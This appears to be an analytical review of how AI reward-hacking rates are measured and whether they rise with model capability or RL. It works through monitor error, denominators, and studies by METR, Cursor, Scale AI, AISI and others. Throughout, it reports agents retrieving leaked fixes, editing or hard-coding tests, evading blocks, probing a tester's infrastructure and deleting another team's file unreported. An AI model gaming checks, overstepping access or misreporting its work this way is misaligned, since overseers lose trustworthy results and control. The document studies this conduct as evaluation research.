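The estimate of six is unreliable because it depends on a single run. With the same totals, the formula gives 12 if the overlap is one and 4 if it is three. The formula also assumes that the two methods work independently, which is unlikely, because a blatant hack that produces an absurd score is easy for both to find and a subtle one is hard for both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any kind of hack that neither method can find. METR concluded only that its counts might be "a significant underestimate", and added that its monitor was crude.

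### Correcting for a monitor's mistakes

When testers know how often a monitor makes mistakes, they can correct its count. Let *p* be the true hacking rate and *f* the share of runs that the monitor flags. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of hacks that it flags, and specificity, *c*, is the share of honest runs that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged runs are a mixture of real hacks and false alarms:

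$$f = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

METR's MALT data suggest realistic values. At a setting where they wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad ones. Suppose, then, that sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity 0.95, and that a monitor flags 5.75 percent of runs. The true rate comes to (0.0575 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.01, or 1 percent. In 10,000 runs the numbers would be:

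| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

About six of every seven flags are false. Anyone who published the flagged share as the hacking rate would exaggerate it almost sixfold.

The corrected figure is also sensitive to small errors in the monitor's specificity. If specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.95, the same 5.75 percent flag rate implies a true rate of −0.3 percent, which is impossible. If it is 0.96, the implied rate is 2.3 percent. Few testers know a monitor's specificity on their own tasks to within a percentage point, so with such a monitor they can't distinguish a true rate of 1 percent from zero. The problem mostly disappears when hacking is common. If the monitor flags 42.5 percent of runs, the corrected rate is 50 percent with a specificity of 0.95 and 49 percent with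 0.94.

Gabor and colleagues note that METR confirmed hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3 percent), and that METR's monitor had a false-positive rate of 4.6 percent and missed 16.7 percent of hacks. If those error rates held across the 789 runs, the monitor would have raised about 35 false alarms and caught 15 real hacks.

METR therefore used its detectors only to select runs for people to read. Human review removes most false alarms but can't recover hacks the monitor missed. In the example above, perfect reviewers would confirm 80 hacks in 10,000 runs and report a rate of 0.8 percent. They could look for the other 20 by reading a random sample of unflagged runs, but a sample of 200 would miss all of them about two-thirds of the time. AISI deliberately accepted that it would miss some hacks. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, checked it against known examples of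 cheating, and presented its rates as lower bounds.

Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as a hack. On one METR task, agents often wrote code to read the answers to some contest questions, wrongly assuming that the answers were available. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the models seemed to have learned the behavior in training, though it acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was cheating. It left out another task because it couldn't tell whether models were breaking a rule on purpose or had forgotten it.

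Finally, a measured hacking rate is subject to sampling error. For 18 hacks in 789 runs, a standard 95 percent interval is about 1.4 to 3.6 percent. The interval should be wider, because repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. If testers find no hacks in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

### What the percentage is a share of

METR reported that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST. On RE-Bench it hacked in about 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually hacked in every run. METR's main suggestion was that the rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get around and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run them.

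Some of the gap may also come from how METR looked for hacks. It read every RE-Bench run in the groups of tasks where it had found hacking, but only the HCAST runs that a monitor had flagged. The more thorough search on RE-Bench would have found more hacks even if o3 had behaved identically on both sets of tasks.

The choice of denominator can change a hacking rate as much as the choice of tasks. Rogero cites a study in which Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. Cursor's auditing model classified 63 percent of the *successful* solutions as having retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. If half of the runs had succeeded, that would be about 32 percent of all runs, plus any cheating in the failed runs. Rogero also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in roughly 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.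 Because METR's figure is a share of all attempts and Cursor's is a share of successes, comparing them would not show which model cheats more.

Counting tasks instead of runs has a similar effect. Suppose a model hacks in 10 percent of runs on every task and testers run each task six times. The chance of at least one hack on a given task is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47 percent. A report could accurately say that the model hacked in 10 percent of runs or on 47 percent of tasks.

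Some transcript collections can't be used to estimate a hacking rate. METR warned that the frequency of labels in its MALT dataset is not a meaningful base rate. It had searched for interesting cases and had told models to misbehave in 1,505 of the runs. The dataset's 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking, equal to 0.9 percent of its 10,919 transcripts, therefore don't show how often models hack. METR also estimates that about 6 percent of the presumed-honest transcripts that nobody reviewed have the wrong label.

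Testers could avoid choosing tasks by studying real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* did this with 8,600 transcripts from a public collection of coding sessions. Part of the aim was to avoid evaluation awareness, since a model doing real work has less reason to think it is being tested. But users set the tasks, so if they give newer models harder work, those models' hacking rate may rise for that reason alone.

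### What cheating does to capability scores

The way testers treat cheating runs can also decide a model's time horizon. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR published three estimates, depending on what it did with the cheating runs:

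| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment has a bias. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate has practically no upper limit.

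According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. A few runs could therefore change the result substantially. METR instead relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Weak tests can inflate scores without anyone noticing a hack. Rajan compared how 134 models and agents did on the 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong solution and on the 35 whose tests had not. Among tasks that programmers had rated equally difficult, the success rate was about 14 percentage points higher on those with weak tests. Some of that difference may be hacking, but honest mistakes can also pass a weak test. All 14 tasks with weak tests also came from two of the twelve software projects, and the models may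 have found those projects easier.

### Reading a published rate

The tester's independence affects how much weight a rate deserves. Developers can see the most, including hidden reasoning and internal use, but outsiders often can't check developers' figures. Gabor and colleagues point out that Anthropic published hacking rates for its Claude 4 and 4.5 models with few details of its classifiers and no data on their accuracy.

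Outside testers may depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and it cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

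For any published rate, it is worth checking:

- Who ran the test, who paid for it or provided access, and who could edit or block the report?
- Which tasks did the testers use, and could a model pass all of them honestly?
- What could the model see and change, and did its instructions forbid the exploit?
- Does the rate count attempts or only successful hacks, and does it include heuristic solutions and honest misunderstandings?
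- Is it a share of runs, of tasks or of successes?
- Which detector found the hacks, and how often does it make mistakes on work of the same kind and length?
- Did people review the flagged runs, and did they read any of the others?
- How many hacks is the figure based on, and how wide is the interval?
- If the rate is part of a comparison, did the tasks, harness and detector stay the same?

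## Comparing model generations

Claim 3 was that the rate of situationally aware reward hacking rises with capability. Published rates include a much wider range of conduct, from tampering with a scorer to looking up a known answer, and the models may not have recognised all of it as unintended. These rates can therefore test only a looser claim, that more capable models reward hack more often.

A fair test runs successive models from one developer on the same tasks, in the same harness and with the same detector, so any difference between them is unlikely to come from the test. Comparisons across developers are weaker because companies train their models differently, so a difference in reward hacking between a Claude model and a GPT model may have little to do with which is more capable.

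Hacking rates from separate studies shouldn't be combined into one trend. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o1-preview hacked in 36 percent of 123 runs of Palisade's chess test, while o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of METR's runs on HCAST. Within the chess test, the rate more than doubled from o1-preview to o3, so comparing the 36 and 0.7 percent figures would wrongly suggest that hacking had almost disappeared.

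The same problem arises within a single benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests of many models on 21 games that offered four types of hack. A model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, and hacking rates varied widely even between planted flaws of the same type.

### Cursor's sealed answers

In June 2026 Cursor published some of the clearest evidence of a rise in reward hacking. It used SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of bugs that programmers have since fixed in public software projects. An agent with internet access may find the official fix online. Some of the test environments also contained the project's later history, including the fix.

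In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain explains that Cursor ran the models in two harnesses. The standard harness gave them access to the project's history and the internet. The strict one removed the history until scoring and blocked the internet, except for software package downloads. The difference between a model's two scores shows roughly how much it gained from finding answers.

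On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gap between the standard and strict scores grew with each release of Claude Opus. At maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest, the gap was 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points but the strict score by only 6.0, so about 60 percent of the apparent progress depended on access to the internet and the project's history.

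The pattern is less regular at other settings. At high effort, one of the settings below maximum, the three models lost 0.9, 3.7 and 3.8 points, so nearly all the growth came with Opus 4.7. For OpenAI's models, the loss fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from 3.8 to 3.4 points at extra-high effort and from 3.5 to 2.6 at high effort. Cursor also found that models tried to hack more often when the prompt told them not to stop working, so the size of these losses depends partly on the instructions.

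On SWE-bench Pro, the strict harness lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point and Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest loss, falling from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. It was weaker than Opus 4.8, which still scored 73.0 percent in the strict harness. Cursor had a reason to discredit public benchmarks, because it sells Composer in competition with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the article recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the largest loss it published was for its own product, which makes selective reporting less likely.

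The drop in score understates how often Opus 4.8 used retrieved fixes. Cursor's auditing model classified 63 percent of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro as using a retrieved fix, but a strict harness that sealed off the answers lowered the score by only 14.1 points, from 87.1 percent to 73 percent. Opus 4.8 had therefore passed about 55 percent of all tasks with a retrieved fix and 32 percent without one. If it still solved that 32 percent in the strict harness, the other 41 points must have come from tasks where it had previously used a retrieved fix. That would mean it could solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself.

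The loss therefore depends on how often a model looks up answers and how often it needs them. Composer may have lost more than Opus 4.8 because it needed the answers more, even if it looked up fewer. This also strengthens the evidence from the Opus models. A stronger model needs fewer answers, so if all three had looked them up equally often, the loss should have shrunk. Because it grew, lookups probably became much more common.

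It is less clear whether the agents knew the lookups were exploits. A programmer at work who found the official fix for a bug would normally use it. In one run, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 because its copy of the program was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. Another agent's conduct is harder to defend because it obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message they required.

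### A rise and a fall in Scale AI's records

Newer models make the comparison less clear. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Their language-model judges recorded a violation only if they found evidence that the agent had deliberately used a specific way around the test and had affected or tried to affect its grade. This standard is closer to the definition of a knowing exploit than Cursor's measure is. Still, an agent can deliberately read a project's history without recognising that the test's designers would object.

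On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's rate rose from 24 percent of passed tasks for Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. These changes are too large to be sampling error. For example, the 95 percent intervals are 60 to 84 percent for Fable 5 and 4 to 25 percent for Fable 5.1.

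The rise in Anthropic's violation rate from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may have been steeper than these figures show. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a task counted as a violation if any successful attempt contained one. If all the attempts succeeded and were independent, Opus 4.7's rate of 24 percent of tasks would correspond to about 9 percent of attempts. On that basis, Fable 5.1, at 11 percent, was no better than Opus 4.7.

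The rise in OpenAI's rates looks smaller under a broader definition that includes passes the judges considered unearned but not provably deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex passed 29 of its 104 tasks this way. Under this definition, the three OpenAI models' rates are 30, 70 and 4 percent.

Little of the later fall is due to a change in which tasks the models passed. When a model stops cheating on a task, it may fail it instead, which removes the task from the calculation. Luo and colleagues checked for this effect by looking only at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of them, or 67 percent, and Fable 5.1 on four.

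A change in the harness could explain much more of the fall. Luo and colleagues used existing records and did not equalise the models' access to the internet or to project histories. Most of the fall came from one kind of violation, reading the fix in a project's history. Across the five benchmarks, the judges recorded 33 such violations for Fable 5 but 7 for Fable 5.1, and 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol but 1 for GPT-6 Astra. If the newer models had run without access to the history, the rate would have dropped even if they were just as inclined to look for the fix. The researchers acknowledge this and don't attribute the fall to better alignment. Differences in access could also explain the earlier rise they reported.

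The trend is much weaker on benchmarks with fewer leaked answers. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.8 cheated on 1 of 67 tasks, Opus 5 on 3, Fable 5 on 1 and Fable 5.1 on 2. Luo and colleagues present parts of this sequence as increases, but the counts are too small to show a trend. OpenAI's models varied more. GPT-5.5 cheated on 1 of 78 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of 78 and GPT-6 Astra on none of 68. GPT-5.6 Sol also stood out for cheating in METR's tests, so OpenAI's peak may reflect one unusual model more than a steady trend.

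### Impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* also suggests a rise, at least outside the Claude family. Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally cheat more. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, cheated on 76 percent of the software repairs in which one test required a wrong value. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of repairs and o3 on 49 percent, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rarely cheated. Each set had 349 tasks, so the five-point difference between GPT-5 and o3 could easily be chance.

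Which of those two models cheats more also depends on the tasks and instructions. The strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contest problems to 1 percent, but o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under them. A researcher who had run only that version would have reported a large improvement from o3 to GPT-5.

Over the same period, Anthropic's newer and more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, cheated less on the impossible repairs than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

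### Three studies without a rise

*SpecBench* reports the clearest decline in reward hacking as capability rises, but its measure makes the result hard to interpret. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. However, nearly all the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests, so the size of the gap depended almost entirely on their hidden-test scores.

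Suppose two models each pass 98 percent of the visible tests. If one passes 90 percent of the hidden tests and the other 60 percent, the gaps between their visible and hidden scores are 8 and 38 points, whether or not either model cheated. The result is therefore close to a finding that stronger models write better programs. Deliberate cheating was rare, though it included a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the test inputs. The comparison also mixes models from several developers.

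*EvilGenie* offers a cleaner comparison because Gabor and colleagues ran four Claude Sonnet models and three OpenAI models in one harness, with GPT-5 as the judge. They found no significant trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. On well-specified problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked far more than any other model, so the fall depends heavily on starting with it. The fall in the Claude results from *ImpossibleBench* also depends heavily on starting with that model. On problems with faulty tests, o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked most, but there were only nine of these.

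Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks outside their benchmark, because models that solved more of the problems tended to hack less.

AISI compared five models in its security tests and found no clear trend with capability. It concluded that the techniques used in training, and not just capability, substantially shape how often a model cheats. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the number of runs at 475 per model. That is enough to calculate how uncertain the rates are. If a model cheats in a share *p* of *n* runs, the standard Wilson interval is

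$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left[p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right],$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3 to 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8 to 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9 to 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8 to 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7 to 10.6% |

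GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview are the only pair whose intervals do not overlap. Testing each pair directly is somewhat more sensitive, and also separates GPT-5.4 from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol from Mythos Preview at the 5 percent level. But five models make ten pairs, so an occasional false difference is likely. All three differences are between models from different developers. The data can't rank any two models from the same developer, which is the comparison that matters most here.

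Even these intervals are too narrow, because repeated runs on one task are not independent. Suppose each model made five attempts at each of 95 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.3. The 475 runs would then give only as much information as about 216 independent runs (475 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)). The interval for GPT-5.4 would widen to about 10 to 19 percent and that for Mythos Preview to about 5 to 12 percent, so even these two intervals would overlap.

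AISI found no trend, which is evidence against a steep increase in this kind of cheating, but it could have missed a slow one. With 475 independent runs per model, testers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 16 percent between two models, but only about a one in six chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent.

### System cards

Rates in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are hard to compare across generations because the tests change, even though a developer could run all its models on the same ones. In its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described occasional special-casing. Six months later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.1, it included tests on impossible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it did not disclose how it had built or scored them.

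OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, warns against comparing scores from different cards. It concerns tests for harmful content, whose policies, graders and datasets change over time, but the same reasoning applies to hacking. OpenAI ran the card's safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings and its capability tests at maximum effort. Effort matters for hacking too. In Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points at high effort and 9.1 at maximum, so two system cards could report different hacking rates for the same model only because the developer had changed the effort setting.

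Figures are more useful when a developer tests its old and new models together, as OpenAI did in its permissions test. The rate in that test fell from 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

### Gray Swan's December 2026 figures

The newest results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, an outside company, launched in December 2026. It covers reward hacking by 20 models. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the testers repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

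Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Other studies might classify this as recklessness rather than cheating.

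Gray Swan reports rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for its GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates.

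GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models, had the lowest hacking rate, which suggests that capability alone does not drive hacking up. However, the figures describe a single date and mix differences in capability with differences between companies. Google's rate seems to have fallen sharply from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon, but Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so the two may not be successive versions of the same product. The difference between 0.8 and 1.1 percent probably amounts to very few runs.

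### The trends side by side

The table covers the studies that compared several models on the same tasks.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Detector | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | Repairs to public software | Score lost when answers were sealed off | Up |
| Jain | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Repairs to public software | Score lost when answers were sealed off | Flat or slightly down |
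| Luo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Repairs to public software | Language-model judges | Up, then down |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Repairs to public software | Language-model judges | Up, then down |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 | Impossible software repairs | Any pass counts as cheating | Up, but o3 and GPT-5 are close |
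| Zhong and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 | Impossible software repairs | Any pass counts as cheating | Down |
| *SpecBench* | Models from several developers | Long programs | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Down with capability |
| Gabor and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 | Contest problems | Language-model judge | Down |
| Gabor and colleagues | All seven models | Contest problems | Language-model judge | No clear trend over time |
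| AISI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Security tests | Monitor | No clear trend |

The steepest rises come from tasks that involve repairing public software, where models could often access the official answer. Cursor's and Scale AI's results for Anthropic's models support each other to some extent. Both companies found more answer retrieval in models released after Opus 4.6, even though they used different detectors and mostly tested different models. But both used SWE-bench Pro, so their agreement may not extend to other kinds of work.

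The Claude results come from different tasks, so they cannot be joined into one history in which hacking fell after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rose up to Fable 5 and then fell again. The early fall was measured on contest problems and impossible tests, and the later rise on tasks with leaked answers. These studies do not show whether Opus 4.6 would have hacked less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks.

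The turning point is clearer for OpenAI's models. In METR's tests, GPT-6 Astra could complete much longer tasks than earlier models, yet its hacking rate was far below GPT-5.6 Sol's in both Scale AI's records and OpenAI's own test. So the looser form of claim 3 fits some sequences of models, such as the Opus models in Cursor's test, but does not hold in general.

### More sophisticated, but not clearly more frequent

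A hacking rate gives a one-line lookup the same weight as a break-in that takes hundreds of steps. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in September 2026, treated frequency and sophistication separately and concluded that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so it has little reason to play down a rising rate, which makes the finding of mixed evidence more credible.

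Rogero's account of 2026 includes several elaborate attempts at reward hacking. Anthropic found that during BrowseComp, a web research test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then searched for the answer key and tried to decode it. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. When Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the team's agents tried other commands to get around the block.

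In another case AISI describes, its staff accidentally misconfigured a security task and made it impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI thought the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. This run counts the same in a hacking rate as one in which a model searched the web for a solution.

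High rates can also come from very simple exploits. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate in Scale AI's records came from reading fixes in a project's history, which may take a single command. Removing the history would sharply lower the rate, but it wouldn't show how the model might behave when only a difficult exploit was available.

Model generations can also be compared by the range of their exploits. Luo and colleagues compared pairs of models on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that both had passed. Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 had not, while Opus 4.7 alone cheated on one. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 Codex had not, and GPT-5.1 Codex alone cheated on one. The newer models took opportunities that the older ones had missed or left alone, though unequal access to the answers could have contributed to the difference.

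Methods of cheating also differ by developer. Zhong and colleagues sorted successful cheats on software repair tasks with contradictory tests into four types. For both GPT-5 and o3, each type made up more than 14 percent of the cheats. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of theirs. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass. Claude Opus 4.1 could presumably have done the same, so the difference may reflect habits from training as much as ability.

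The evidence that reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated comes from individual incidents, and people are more likely to publish the striking ones. There is also no agreed scale for sophistication. Newer agents work for longer and often have internet access, which gives them more opportunity for elaborate schemes. Still, the increase in sophistication is hard to dispute, because earlier models could not have carried out an operation like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

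Sophistication in this sense doesn't establish claim 4, that misbehaviour will go from crude to subtle, because an exploit can become more elaborate without becoming harder to notice. For example, the model in AISI's misconfigured test set off an alarm, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans.

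## Separating capability from training and task difficulty

In Cursor's test, Claude Opus 4.8, the more capable model, gained more from looking up answers than Opus 4.6 did. This doesn't show that capability caused the difference, because developers change many things between releases. A newer model has usually had more RL, in different training environments, and different alignment training, which is intended to make it honest and well behaved. It also fails at different tasks. Any of these differences could change the hacking rate even if capability had no effect.

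### How capability and hacking could be connected

Greater capability could raise or lower the rate of reward hacking. A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss and carry them out without mistakes. But it also solves more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating. That changes when people give it harder tasks, which it again rarely solves honestly.

Attempts to cheat and successful cheating need to be counted separately, as a 2025 review by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows. CAISI searched its past tests on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which a model must find a secret string. All 14 models in one part of the review had tried to guess the string on at least one challenge, and none had succeeded. Only o3 and GPT-5 had solved challenges by finding the answers online, o3 once and GPT-5 three times. A tester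 who counted only successes would have seen cheating begin with the most capable models, although weaker ones had also tried shortcuts.

RL could also make hacking and capability rise together without either causing the other. Training on programming tasks makes a model better at programming, but if the tests have gaps, it also reinforces ways of passing them without solving the task. The size of this effect depends on the training environments. *Maco-RL* (2026) and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) both describe agents that earned reward during training by retrieving the official fix for a bug, and developers who then blocked the methods the agents had used. A model trained after such methods are blocked may hack less than its predecessor, even with more RL. Alignment training could also reduce hacking, so a falling trend is as hard to interpret as a rising one.

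Cotra and Ngo blamed flawed rewards as well as capability, so evidence that RL drives hacking would fit their explanation, but that evidence would not support claim 3 as a rule about capability.

### The same models before and after RL

Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes some of these problems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this for four pairs of open-weight models. In three pairs, the developer had used RL to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model: DeepSeek's V3 into R1, Mistral Medium 3 into Magistral 1.2, and Qwen 2.5 32B into QwQ-32B. The fourth pair was two stages of OLMo 3, the first of which had already been trained on other models' written reasoning. The two models in each pair had the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain a difference between them.

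The researchers used eight settings, three of which involved coding. Two of these were sets of easy and hard contest problems with one faulty test, much like those in *ImpossibleBench*. The third was a data-entry job in which one of the task files was empty, and a script checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. A model counted as hacking if it invented an answer, such as a summary of an article it had never seen, without mentioning that the file was empty.

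In the customer service setting, a model hacked if it withheld its rating link more often from rude customers than from friendly ones. An email assistant hacked if it hid a message recommending a rival assistant more often than a similar message about an unrelated product. A sales agent could log invalid sales to reach its quota. In two multiple-choice settings, a wrong or harmful answer would earn the most points, according to the prompt.

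The version with more RL hacked more in all four pairs. The relative increases ranged from 32 percent for OLMo to 170 percent, and an increase of 170 percent would take a model from hacking in 10 percent of runs to 27 percent. The hacking rate averaged over the pairs rose in seven of the eight settings. The average increase was 43 percent in the settings without coding and 301 percent, or about fourfold, in the settings with coding.

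Part of the rise in the coding settings may reflect the models' greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues caution that the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, which could make hacking impossible for them. A model that can't save its answers correctly will have a hacking rate of zero, however willing it is to cheat. Choosing a multiple-choice answer or hiding an email takes little skill, so the 43 percent rise is better evidence that RL made the models more inclined to hack.

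After RL, the models also mentioned more often that they could score well without doing the task. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had started to think about this or had only started to write it down. They also had no access to the leading developers' training environments, so they couldn't tell whether RL had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a general style of reasoning that led to them.

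These pairs show the effect of RL as developers used it, including its effect on capability. The same study also varied reasoning effort, which came closer to changing capability alone because each model's training stayed the same. All six models in this test hacked more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking, and the two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. If extra reasoning makes a model more capable, then the added capability had a weak and inconsistent effect on hacking in this test.

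Among the leading models in the study, Grok 4 hacked most, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 hacked least. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked most on *EvilGenie*'s well-specified problems, so even a model's rank depends on the tasks.

### Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek's models

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared 13 models on longer jobs that they could complete honestly. The four families of jobs, each with six steps, were building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing missing records. Agents could run commands and Python code, and their instructions did not mention cheating. Shortcuts existed because the setup copied common testing practice. For example, an agent might find the grader's metadata next to its input files or be able to read the script that would check its submission.

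A program searched each run's log for six kinds of exploit, including tampering, faked intermediate results and the use of leaked answers. Thaman manually checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs and found three false alarms and no missed hacks.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero came from the same pretrained model, but V3 was then trained mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero was trained with RL directly. V3 hacked in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. Because R1-Zero also lacked whatever V3 had learned from its examples about good conduct, Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence that hacking is associated with RL-dominated training, but does not claim to have isolated the effect of RL.

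The results for R1, which DeepSeek also trained to be generally helpful, suggest that this caution is justified. R1's hacking rate was 1.56 times V3's in the eight settings described above, while R1-Zero's rate here was 23 times V3's. The two comparisons used different tasks, but R1-Zero's lack of this helpfulness training may explain some of its larger increase.

The overall gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the breakdown by task family is less reliable. The published confidence intervals imply about 275 scored results per model, so V3's overall rate corresponds to about two hacks. Yet the benchmark lists a rate above zero for V3 in all four families, which would require at least four hacks.

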